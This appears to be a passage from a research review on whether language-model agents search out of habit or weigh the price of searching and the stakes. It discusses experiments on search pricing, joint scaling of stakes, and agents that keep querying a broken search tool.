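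The two models differ once conditions change. If the price rises to 0.40, the first stops searching for treaties and the second keeps searching. Liu and colleagues show that this difference matters in practice. They point out that a model can learn to predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the task or by continuing the usual sequence of clicks. To tell these methods apart, they replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong and counted how often models still took that action.

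The rate generally rose as the models trained on more recorded actions. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the recorded actions. The researchers then penalized the model during training when its predictions became less dependent on the task. The model's average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

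A policy could also store the right response to some changes. For example, a model might have learned to search less whenever a prompt mentions a budget. The more kinds of change a stored rule handles correctly, the less it matters to a developer that the model isn't planning. But the developer still has to find out where the rule fails, and the distinction between habit and goal remains useful for that.

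### What a failure to respond can show

The usual evidence for a habit is that behaviour persists after a change that should have stopped it. This has been surprisingly hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. Two of these tried to replicate the only earlier study in which longer training had that effect. In one, participants pressed keys to earn chocolates and popcorn for either one day or three, averaging about 2,100 and 11,400 presses respectively. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Both groups cut back on pressing for that snack by a similar amount.

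One possible explanation is that people form habits but can override them when they pay attention. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) gave half their participants something else to hold in memory during the test, and these participants responded more often than the others to signals for outcomes that had lost their value. So a model that searches less when the price rises may still have a habit of searching that its reasoning suppresses. Researchers could test for this by making the model decide without writing out its reasoning. If the price then no longer affects how much it searches, the model may have a hidden habit, or it may have failed to take in the price.

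Persistence is ambiguous for the same reason. De Wit and colleagues note that someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test can't distinguish the two. Someone who never noticed the change would also keep responding. To check for this in an experiment with electric shocks, the researchers asked participants, some time after disconnecting one electrode, how sure they had been that its signal no longer meant a shock. But noticing a change may not be enough to alter behavior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models in simple grid worlds often represented relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

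Everitt and colleagues' measurement method could help here. Researchers would ask the model, in separate sessions, whether a search on each question is worth its price, then calculate the score it would get by following its own judgements. Suppose that searching at random scores 0.60, following those judgements would score 0.70, and the model's actual choices score 0.62. The model would be using only a fifth of the ability it has shown, which would be a reason to suspect a habit. If following its judgements also scored 0.60, its failure to respond to the price would not be evidence for or against habit, because the model could not tell which searches were worth making.

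## Whether search changes with its price and with the stakes

A model that ignores the price of a search may search from habit, or it may be unable to tell which searches are worth their price. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling the model how likely it is to be right with and without a search. If the model then begins to respond to the price, it could already weigh a search's benefit against its price and lacked only the estimates. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-8B in *Calibrate-Then-Act*.

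### Responding to a stated price

In their search task, the model answered 1,000 questions, many of them about obscure facts. It could answer at once or retrieve documents first. A right answer scored 1 without retrieval but only $\gamma$ after it. The researchers drew $\gamma$ at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question and gave it to the model, so a low $\gamma$ meant an expensive search. If $p_0$ is the chance of being right from memory and $p_1$ is the chance after retrieval, retrieving pays when

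$$\gamma\,p_1 > p_0$$

When the model always retrieved, it got 57.8% of the questions right. If we take this as $p_1$, retrieval has an expected score of 0.289 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, so the model should retrieve unless it has at least a 29% chance of answering correctly from memory. When $\gamma$ is 0.1, it should retrieve only if that chance is below 6%.

| Condition | Questions searched | Accuracy | Average score |
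|---|---|---|---|
| Never searching | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searching | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model chooses, without written reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model chooses, with written reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model chooses, with written reasoning and the probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without written reasoning, the model searched on almost every question, whatever the penalty for searching. This looks like a habit, because recognizing that losing 90% of the score is a large penalty takes no careful arithmetic. Van Timmeren and colleagues' participants also looked more habitual when they were distracted. But a model may need to write out its steps before it can use any number in a prompt, in which case the result shows a limit on calculation.

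When the model wrote out its reasoning, it searched on far fewer questions but still responded only weakly to the price. Ding and colleagues report that the model sometimes mentioned the price in its reasoning without basing the decision on it. Often it answered if it came up with a plausible answer and searched if it didn't. This rule partly accounts for what the model knows, but not for what a search would add or the price of searching.

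The researchers obtained the probabilities by asking the model how confident it was in each answer, then correcting these figures using its record on other questions. Before the correction, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Since it got only about 23% of the questions right from memory, most of that gap must be overconfidence. This counts against Zeng and colleagues' explanation that models call tools too often because they underestimate their knowledge. A model this overconfident should search too little, but without written reasoning it searched nearly every time.

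When the prompt included the corrected probabilities, the model searched more often at low prices and less often at high ones. Its choices also matched the best policy more often than in the other conditions. The average score rose by only 0.01, which could be chance with 1,000 questions, so the change in when the model searched is better evidence than the change in its score.

The researchers also tested the model on a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can open a box to check it, which multiplies its eventual score by $\gamma$, or commit to a box. The model followed the researchers' policy on 94% of 100 puzzles when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and on 23% when the prompt left the probabilities out. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the policy always starts with the most likely box, which the model can pick only a third of the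 time without the probabilities. A more informative comparison is between the 94% and the 20% the model achieved with the same probabilities but no written reasoning.

(The policy itself is only approximately optimal. It opens the most likely box whenever that box's probability is below $\gamma$. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a $\gamma$ of 0.6, opening a box first gives an expected score of 0.48, but committing at once gives 0.50.)

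So this model can take the price of a search into account if the prompt contains every number it needs and it has room to work through them. A defender of the habit view could reply that the probabilities turn the decision into a mathematics exercise, which the model has practised, and that this shows little about how it searches when the numbers are missing. That seems right for ordinary use, but it also means that a model that is insensitive to price there may still be capable of goal-directed search.

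### What training on varied prices teaches

A reward that includes a penalty for each action might teach a model to weigh that penalty, provided its size varies enough during training. Ding and colleagues tested this with a programming task. The model had to read a data file without knowing three features of its layout: the character that separates the columns, the quotation mark, and whether to skip a header row. It could check any one of these features, or write and run code based on a guess. Each check multiplied the score by one discount factor, and each run multiplied it by another. The filename gave a hint, and the most likely value of each feature was right about 67% of the time.

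Suppose each check multiplies the score by 0.75. If the model follows the hints, it guesses all three features correctly about 30% of the time. It could check all three features and then run the code, or it could run the code first and, if that fails, check all three and run it again. If a failed run shows only that at least one guess was wrong, the expected scores are as follows.

| Price of running code | Checking first | Running code first |
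|---|---|---|
| Low (each run multiplies the score by 0.87) | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| High (each run multiplies the score by 0.32) | 0.13 | 0.12 |

An agent that weighed how much each action reduces its reward would run the code first when running it reduces the reward little compared with checking, and check first when it reduces the reward a lot. Qwen3-8B never ran code before checking at any of the four relative discounts tested. The researchers then trained it with a reward that included the discounts, using every training task at all four settings. The average number of checks fell from 2.67 to 2.13 and the average score rose from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model still always checked first.

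This weakens the argument that penalizing searches in the reward will produce a model that weighs the benefit of each search against its penalty. Training did produce a better policy, but that policy started the same way whatever the penalties were, as we would expect from a habit.

Ignorance of what filenames indicate could also explain the fixed order. There are three possible separators, two quotation marks and two options for the header, so a model that can infer nothing from the filename has only a one in twelve chance of guessing the whole layout. In the example above, checking first would be very slightly better for such a model even when the penalty for running code is small (0.365 compared with 0.362). The fixed order may therefore have been a reasonable choice.

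The researchers gave the model estimates of layouts from a small separate network trained to predict them from filenames. With these estimates, the model checked more before running code as running it became more expensive, both before and after reinforcement learning. This makes ignorance of the likely layouts a likelier explanation than habit for the model's fixed order. However, reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to use the link between filenames and layouts, although the link was there to learn in the training tasks.

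### Knowing what a search will add

If models respond poorly to prices because they lack estimates of the benefit of searching, the next questions are whether such estimates can be made and how useful they are. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured the benefit directly. They saved a model's work on a question and continued from that point in two ways. The model either answered from what it already had or could run up to three more searches before answering. By repeating each continuation, usually four times, they estimated how much searching raised the chance of a right answer. For example, the model gave the right birthplace for Leonard Nathan in one of four runs without searching and in all four runs with it.

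On a set of 400 questions, allowing searches raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and the average number of tokens per question from 1,069 to 6,829. At the study's reference price of 0.005 per thousand tokens, with a right answer worth 1, the extra tokens cost 0.029 per question and the extra accuracy is worth 0.042, so always searching is slightly better than never searching. But the gain in accuracy varied widely between questions. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, it averaged 5.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points.

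The researchers then compared rules for deciding when to search with the better of two baselines, always searching and never searching. A rule based on each question's approximate gain and the average cost beat that baseline by 2.48 points (hundredths of a right answer). A rule based on each question's cost and the average gain beat it by 0.68 points, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 1.73. Using both the gain and the cost for each question beat it by 2.49 points, almost the same as the first rule.

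This is because the costs are small compared with how much the gain varies between searches. If one search costs 0.02 and another costs 0.04, an agent should treat them differently only when the expected gain is between 0.02 and 0.04. But an agent that can identify searches that add nothing will save their full cost by skipping them.

These rules relied on extra runs of the same question, which the researchers did not charge for. In actual use, those runs would add to the cost, and avoiding them would require predicting the gain from more searching in advance, which proved difficult. When the researchers asked a language model to forecast its chance of being right with and without more searching, its error about the gain was 68% larger than if it had assumed the average gain on every question. The model made these forecasts without reasoning first, which may have made them less accurate.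 But statistical predictors fitted to past results also explained less than 2% of the variation in gain.

Uncertainty was a poor guide to how much searching would help. One rule had the model answer twice from memory and search only if the two answers disagreed. Compared with always searching, this saved 3,451 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 1.87 points. The saved tokens are worth about 1.73 points at the reference price, so the rule was slightly worse than always searching even without counting the two trial answers, and 1.25 points worse with them. A model that searches only when it is unsure will sometimes search on questions that searching can't settle, and skip searches that would have corrected a consistent mistake.

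Ning and colleagues applied the price when they scored the runs, so their experiment shows what information a price-sensitive model would need, not how models respond to a price. In a test where models do face a price, a goal-directed model that can't predict how much searching will help on each question has no reason to drop its least useful searches first. On the set of 400 questions, it should always search while the price is below about 0.007 per thousand tokens and never search above that cutoff. A model that cuts its searches indiscriminately as the price rises may therefore be goal-directed, but it is much harder to argue that a model is goal-directed if it keeps searching at 20 times the cutoff.

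Wu, Lee and colleagues found that most models made fewer search calls as the price rose but chose poorly which questions to search on. Those poor choices may reflect the difficulty of predicting how much a search will help more than the models' reasons for searching.

### Learning to stop

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which continuing to search was plainly too expensive. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on simulated planning problems, then compared it with the original on a task with 14 options. Inspecting an option reveals its value, and each inspection has its own price. The model's net result is the value of the option it chooses minus the total price of its inspections.

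Both versions found an option worth 93.29 within their first few inspections. The untrained model then inspected all 14 options, paid 134 and chose the option it had already found, for a net result of −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and chose the same option, for a net result of 66.29.

The six inspections that the trained model skipped would have cost 107 in total, or about 18 each, and that total is more than its best option was worth. If such an inspection had a 10% chance of revealing a better option, that option would have to be worth about 180 more than the current best, or roughly 273, to justify the price. Without some reason to expect options that valuable, the untrained model should have stopped.

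The untrained model wrote that it was checking a few more options in case it was missing a better one. A model trying to find the best option at any price would behave this way, and so would one that habitually inspects everything on a list. Shen and colleagues give this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model made this mistake. On their scale, inspecting everything scores 0 and making only the best single inspection, chosen with hindsight, scores 1. The untrained model averaged 0.310 over 100 tasks of this kind, so it must have done better than inspecting everything in at least 31 of them.

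In another example, the same untrained model made the opposite mistake and stopped searching too early. It wrote that it needed to inspect the items to learn their profits, but it inspected only four of the eight before it began committing to choices. The trained model inspected all eight before it planned anything. The untrained model's opposite mistakes are further evidence against a general tendency to gather information.

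The average scores give little support for the idea that the trained model had learned to weigh prices in general. The 14-option example might suggest that it had, because the training problems involved managing stock, routing vehicles and negotiating deals, and none was a search with a price for each inspection. But the model's mean score on priced search rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, the smallest improvement among the 11 kinds of problem tested. On a related task without inspection prices, where the model sees options one at a time and can't go back, the score rose from 0.350 to 0.767. No agent can reliably score 1 on either task, because that requires hindsight, but this doesn't explain why one score improved so much more than the other.

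These results come from one training run, and the researchers didn't vary the price of an inspection while keeping the options the same. Doing so would test whether the trained model was responding to prices. For example, they could raise the price of the ninth inspection from 2 to 20 and see whether the model stops earlier. If it stopped after eight at both prices, it might just have learned to inspect about half the list.

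One study of medical diagnosis did change the price of a test, but it retrained the model afterwards. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose patients with abdominal pain. The model could request one test at a time, such as a scan or a blood count, and see the result before choosing the next step. It received a reward for a correct diagnosis and a penalty for each test, in proportion to a price based on one hospital's charges. The researchers scaled the penalties so that ordering every test, for a total of $9,890, would cancel the whole reward. A $71 blood count therefore cancelled about 0.7% of it.

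They then raised the penalty for a blood count to 10, while the penalty for every other test was between 0 and 1, and trained the model again. The share of cases in which it requested a blood count fell from 19.2% to 2.5%, or from roughly 46 patients to 6 in a test set of about 240. The model also became slightly less accurate, as we would expect if the blood count was useful, with one measure of diagnostic performance falling from 84.1 to 81.9.

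Bani-Harouni and colleagues take this result as clear evidence of sensitivity to prices. The result shows that training is sensitive to prices, but the model's prompt lists the available tests without their prices, so the model had no stated price to consider when it made its decision. Training could have produced the whole effect by making the words "Complete Blood Count" less likely. It might instead have taught the model that blood counts are expensive, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

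The researchers also retrained the model after changing all the prices slightly, for example by raising the price of a CT scan from 1,306 to 1,325 dollars. Its average spending on tests fell only slightly, from 1,296 to 1,276 dollars per patient. This result doesn't distinguish habit from calculation, because under either explanation spending should change little when prices change by a few percent.

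Researchers could make the experiment informative by putting the price list in the prompt. They would train the model on many different lists, then show it a new one in which the blood count is far more expensive, without any further training. If the model was less likely to request a blood count for the very first patient, punishment for requesting blood counts could not be the cause. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* also includes a condition in which the prompt states a price.

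### Raising the value of a right answer

Whether a search is worth making depends on the stakes as well as the price. Suppose a search costs 0.05 and raises the chance of a right answer by 0.04. If a right answer is worth 1, the expected benefit is 0.04, which is less than the search costs. If a right answer is worth 10, the expected benefit is 0.40, and the search is well worth making. A goal-directed model should therefore search more when the stakes rise, even if the question, its own knowledge and the search engine stay the same.

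A model could pass this test without calculating anything. If thorough research often accompanied requests about patients, court cases or large sums of money in its training data, it could have learned to search more whenever a prompt sounds serious. To detect this, researchers can multiply the value of a right answer and the price of a search by the same number.

| Value of a right answer | Price of a search | Expected benefit of the search | Worth searching? |
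|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |

The last two prompts describe equally high stakes, so a model that reacts only to serious-sounding words or large rewards will search more in both than in the first. A goal-directed model will search more only when the price stays at 0.05. Multiplying both sides of $V(p_1 - p_0) > c$ by ten doesn't change the decision, so this joint-scaling test works even if researchers don't know how much the search would help.

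A test of whether the stakes affect search needs some questions on which searching helps a little. A search is worth making in all three rows if the gain is 0.30, and in none of them if the gain is zero. A test with only very easy or very hard questions would therefore find no effect of the stakes, even in an ideal reasoner.

Joint scaling can also miss a habit. A model might have learned to search more when it sees a large reward and less when it sees a high price, and the two effects might cancel out. Researchers could guard against this by using several multipliers and some mismatched pairs, such as a value multiplied by ten and a price multiplied by three. A model that calculates would search in that case, since 0.40 exceeds 0.15. Two habits are unlikely to give the right answer for every combination.

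A goal-directed model could also fail the test if its goal includes something that the prompt doesn't multiply. Suppose it counts the extra text from a search as a loss of 0.02, whatever the prompt says about points. A search with a benefit of 0.06 and a stated price of 0.05 then isn't worth making, because the price and the loss total 0.07. When the prompt multiplies the points by ten, the benefit is 0.60 and the total is 0.52, so the model should search. A small increase in searching under joint scaling is therefore ambiguous, particularly if it appears only on questions close to the threshold. An increase on questions where a search is clearly not worth its price would be better evidence that the model is reacting to the wording.

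A study can't test the effect of the stakes alone if it sets the price of a search relative to the value of a right answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, each search removes a share of the reward, so making a right answer worth ten times as much would also raise the price of a search tenfold, and the best policy would stay the same. Ning and colleagues define their price as the cost of tokens divided by the value of a right answer. Their reference price of 0.005 fits a user who pays $1 per million tokens and values a right answer at $0.20, but also one who pays $10 and values it at $2. Either study could state the full amounts in the prompt to test whether search changes when both rise together, but testing the value of an answer on its own requires a price that doesn't depend on that value.

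### Evidence on how models treat stakes

An experiment on clarifying questions comes closest to testing whether the stakes matter. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can ask a user questions before it acts. A language model estimates how likely each possible answer is, then how those estimates would change after each reply the user might give. A formula outside the model calculates the expected improvement from each question and subtracts a penalty for asking. The system asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when no question has a positive net value.

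They tested it on a guessing game, where the right animal was worth 1, and on medical cases, where the right diagnosis was worth 10. In one comparison, each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both tasks. To be worth asking, a question therefore had to raise the expected chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points in the game, but by only more than half a point in the medical cases. The system kept asking questions in the medical cases because the expected gain from even moderately informative ones exceeded the penalty.

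That is the correct response to higher stakes, but the formula guarantees it. The language model supplied only the probabilities, not how much the stakes mattered. The two tasks also differ in much more than the stakes, since one has 100 possible animals and the other has 15 diseases and a doctor's conversation to read. When the researchers simply told the models to ask questions if needed, results were inconsistent and worse than with the more structured methods.

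The system also shows how a correct formula can fail when its inputs are wrong. On the two tasks combined, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a price of 0.05 per question, it earned 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative the researchers tuned. At a price of 0.20, it earned −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have earned 0. With accurate estimates, a system that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the price would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. The system was still asking questions to serve a goal, but it relied on wrong estimates, and its behavior would look like habit to anyone who saw only the number of questions.

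Better evidence on joint scaling comes from a game that involves no searching. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers stated the outcomes as penalties and multiplied all of them by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not the incentives, so a player that cares only about the penalties should play the same way at every scale.

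None of the five models did. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

For every model, the variation was larger than chance would explain. Grok mostly betrayed its partner when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. Other models changed in different directions, so no simple rule such as "higher stakes make models more cautious" fits all five. The scale also changed the effect of instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, and at larger scales this reversed.

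The largest changes occurred at the low end, where many of the penalties were decimals. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the models were reacting to the size of the numbers or to the way they were written. The game's story, in which two suspects face interrogation, also stayed the same at every scale, so a model that cared about something else in the story might have had a reason to change its play. But that reason would not easily justify a change as large as Grok's.

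If changing only the units affects how a model cooperates, it might also affect how the model searches. Researchers who multiply only the value of a right answer could then mistake a reaction to large numbers for a response to the stakes. Suppose the share of questions on which a model searches rises by 20 percentage points when the value alone increases tenfold, and by 15 percentage points when the value and the price both increase tenfold, which changes only the units. Most of the apparent effect of the stakes would then be a reaction to the numbers or the wording. Researchers could reduce the problem by avoiding decimals, for example by starting with 100 points for a right answer and 5 points per search, then using 1,000 and 50.

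If a model searches the same amount whatever the stakes, a probe might help explain why. Researchers could train one to tell high-stakes requests from trivial ones using the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the model may have information about the stakes that it isn't using to decide how much to search. But the probe could also be detecting the same serious-sounding words that might trigger a habit, so researchers would have to test it on pairs of prompts that differ only in how much a right answer matters.

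None of these studies keeps the question the same, raises the value of a right answer, and counts how often the model searches. This experiment would need only three versions of each prompt and a set of questions on which searching helps a little, with no retraining. So far, the evidence that models respond to incentives when they search comes almost entirely from studies that vary the price of searching.

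## Whether search stops when results are useless

A search can lose its value even when its price and the stakes stay the same, because the search tool may keep returning text that no longer helps. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests what models do in this situation, using a version of contingency degradation. In this test, a goal-directed searcher should become more likely to stop as useless results accumulate. The researchers deliberately broke a search tool and recorded each model's judgment of the results separately from its next action.

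### A search tool that stops helping

The models answered questions that each needed facts from two articles. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. At each step, a model could search the library, look for a keyword in the current article, or give its answer. It had eight actions per question, including the answer, and was marked wrong if it used them all without answering. The basic prompt didn't mention the limit or the penalty.

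The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's library. In one condition they replaced every result. In others the tool recovered after one, two or three bad results, failed only from the third result on, or never failed. If the tool recovered, a model that had given up at the first bad result would miss what it could still find. A model that never gave up would use all its actions on a tool that stayed broken.

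The researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to judge in one word whether a result was useful. They kept this exchange out of the original conversation, so it could not affect the model's next action. In further copies, they asked three of the models to estimate their chances of being right if they continued and if they answered immediately.

### Telling the evidence from the clock

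A model that answers after five useless results may be responding to the results or only to the number of steps. If the tool fails from the start, every step adds a useless result, so these runs can't separate the two explanations. The researchers therefore compared decisions at the same step after different histories. For example, a model might judge all five results useless in one run, but judge the second useful and the other four useless in another. The table shows what three simple agents would do next in each case.

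| Agent | All five results useless | Only the second result useful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at its sixth action | Answers | Answers | 0 |
| Waits for its last action | Searches | Searches | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | Answers | Searches | 1 |

The researchers pooled this difference over decisions made after three to six results. In their simulations, the agents that followed the clock or the deadline scored 0. The agent that waited for five useless results in a row scored only +0.38, because it makes the same choice after either history when it has seen only three or four results. A cruder measure compares how often an agent answers after four or five bad results with how often it answers after one or two. The agent that followed the clock scored +0.50 on that measure, which would have made it look responsive to evidence.

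An agent that stops only after seven useless results in a row also gets a pooled score of 0, because the comparison ends before it would stop.

### Searching on after five useless results

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded labeled the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them also distinguished useful results from useless ones. When a paragraph with the needed facts first appeared, four of the models labeled it useful 77% to 98% of the time, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

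Yet after judging results irrelevant five times in a row, five of the seven models tested answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered one of 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284, but when the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right. In one run, it called every result irrelevant, recalled at the sixth step that someone named Barlow was in a band, and still kept searching until it reached its action limit. It answered the same question correctly when the software made it stop.

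The three smallest models behaved the same way on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, where they answered at most 3% of the time after judging the results useless five times. Unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognise, so the researchers also tested failed searches that returned on-topic paragraphs without the needed facts. The four open models judged 84% to 97% of these results useless, and answered after five such judgments on 2% to 23% of questions.

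### Telling the models more

The models may have lacked some piece of information that would have led them to stop. To test this, the researchers added possible missing pieces to the prompt one at a time. The table gives the score for the difference between histories. A positive number means a model answered more often after an unbroken run of useless results.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
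|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated limit | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, limit and a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
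| Software enforces the stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

A model with an earlier useful result has something to base an answer on, so it may sensibly answer sooner. This could produce a negative score even if useless results didn't make the model more likely to keep searching. When the researchers estimated the two effects separately, each additional useless result changed the smaller models' chance of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01 under the basic prompt.

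Allowing Llama and Qwen2.5-7B to answer from memory made little difference to how many questions they got right. Qwen3-8B stopped searching earlier when allowed to do so, but it did so regardless of the evidence. Its success rate rose from 0.7% to 20.0% with a tool that stayed broken, but fell from 50.0% to 36.7% with a tool that recovered after three bad results. With the tool that recovered, it answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real results.

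The stated limit came with a counter of the remaining actions and a warning that unanswered questions count as wrong. With a broken tool, Llama now answered 215 of the 300 questions instead of 4, and Qwen3-8B answered 235 instead of 8, while Qwen2.5-7B went only from 156 to 175. These three models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the models made about twice as many tool calls but were right no more often. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, typically answered at its sixth action, and only one action later under the doubled limit, but it answered just as often when an earlier result had been useful.

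The stopping rule was to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, while the other two answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Models may judge each result correctly but lose count, so the researchers also wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and asked the model to weigh searching further against answering. None of the three smaller models stopped based on the count.

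In the table's last row, the software removed every option except answering once the model had judged five results in a row useless, so the rule guaranteed the positive scores there. The rise in average success, of 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5, is more informative. When the researchers replaced the models' judgments with random ones, the three smaller models did worse, so their own judgments contained useful information that they were not acting on.

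### Whether the models had a reason to carry on

These results count against the idea that a model's own judgments guide its search, but continuing to search could still serve a goal. Under the basic prompt, searching carries no penalty and the model knows of no limit, so as far as it can tell, it loses nothing by continuing. With a stated limit, an agent that faces no penalty for searching can keep searching until its last action, then use that action to answer. The smaller models often did this, and the timing of their answers moved with the limit. Their behaviour under a stated limit is therefore weak evidence of habit.

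A better test is a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer and deducts 0.05 for each search. After five useless results, a model that waits until its last action to answer loses another 0.1 points on two more searches. That is worthwhile only if it expects them to raise its chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The three smaller models still usually waited until the last action. Their scores after the deduction differed by only −0.009 to +0.012 from their scores when the prompt gave only the limit.

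The models might have expected the tool to recover. In the main conditions, a tool that failed on its first five calls never recovered, but the models had no way to know that. In another version, the tool recovered after five bad results. Qwen3-8B answered 41.0% of those questions correctly when it could decide for itself when to answer, but only 19.7% when the software made it answer after five results had been judged useless. How long an agent should keep searching depends on how often tools recover, and the prompt didn't include that information.

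The models' reported beliefs help test this explanation, although the researchers collected them in runs without a price. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it carried on, so misjudgment may explain its searching. Misjudgment explains the other two models' searching less well. By Llama's own reports, answering at once was the better choice at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. The reported probabilities may not match whatever drives the decision, but taken at face value, they imply that these two models usually kept searching when answering was the better choice.

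A further experiment added a slower and more expensive backup search, which the prompt said to use when the main search gave no useful results. When the main search was broken, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually right after the first useless result. The score is weak evidence of whether these models switched for a good reason, because a model that switches at once never builds up a run of useless results. The switching does show that their persistence in the main experiment was not a reflex to repeat a failing search regardless of the alternatives. It could still have been a habit of looking for a source before answering, since they could keep doing that with the backup. They may also have switched because the prompt told them when to use the backup.

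By its fourth action, Llama had switched to the backup tool on only 17% of questions. It answered 5% of questions correctly when the main tool was broken and 50% when it worked, although the backup would have found the same paragraphs. The chance that the main tool would recover doesn't explain well why Llama rarely switched, because it could have tried the backup and then returned to the main tool.

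### Larger models and other kinds of training

When Qwen3-32B could reason at length before each action, it answered 97% of questions with a broken tool, up from 11% without that reasoning. But it stopped early whether or not stopping made sense. When the tool recovered after two bad results, the model answered 47% of questions before it had seen a real result. Its score was +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.17, so it may still respond moderately to the evidence. When it was also given a stated limit, it showed signs of such a response, but these are based on few decisions.

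Training with a reward for right answers did not solve the problem either. When the search tool was broken, *Search-R1*'s model answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45%. Its chance of answering at each step did not rise as the failures continued. The model also judged 89% of real results useless, so the researchers did not interpret the score based on its judgments.

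Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than the small models did when the prompt stated a price. When the tool was broken, it answered 98.5% of questions, typically at its seventh action. Its average success across conditions rose from 51.8% to 66.3%. The timing of its answers still didn't depend on how long the tool had been failing. It is unclear whether the price caused the improvement, because the same prompt also gave permission to answer from memory and stated the limit, and the researchers did not test Haiku with only the permission and the limit. When the prompt stated the stopping rule in words, Haiku's decision to stop depended slightly on the evidence.

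Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without prompting. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result on. It answered on 69 of 100 questions with a broken tool. However, when left alone, it used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the software's rule would have made it stop. This exception is tentative, because it rests on only 100 questions and an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, but it suggests that more capable models may be better at stopping when results are useless.

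### When the query is the model's own

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, blame distorted judgment instead. They argue that a model is less objective about a search because it made that search. To test this, they collected 245 cases in which three annotators agreed that the search results were clearly irrelevant. Searching again with a different query was the correct next step, and opening one of the irrelevant pages was a mistake.

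Each model received the same results twice, once in a conversation that recorded the model itself calling the search tool and once as reference material from outside. Almost all the models did about 15% to 30% better when the results appeared as reference material.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models call useless results useless almost every time, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored the model's next action and did not ask it separately whether the results were relevant. The one-word judgments in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* were accurate even though they came from copies of conversations that included the model's own searches. So a model can recognise that its own search has failed, at least when the failure is obvious, and still act as if it had succeeded. Its judgments may well become less accurate too when results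 look more relevant, as ordinary web results often do.

We would also expect a habit to produce the difference between the two forms, because the results were the same and only the layout of the conversation changed. Opening a page is usually the next step after a search call and its results, so the recorded call might trigger that step without affecting the model's opinion of the results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep the recorded call but attribute it to another model. The model should then do better if it is attached to its own choices, but a habit triggered by the layout should persist.

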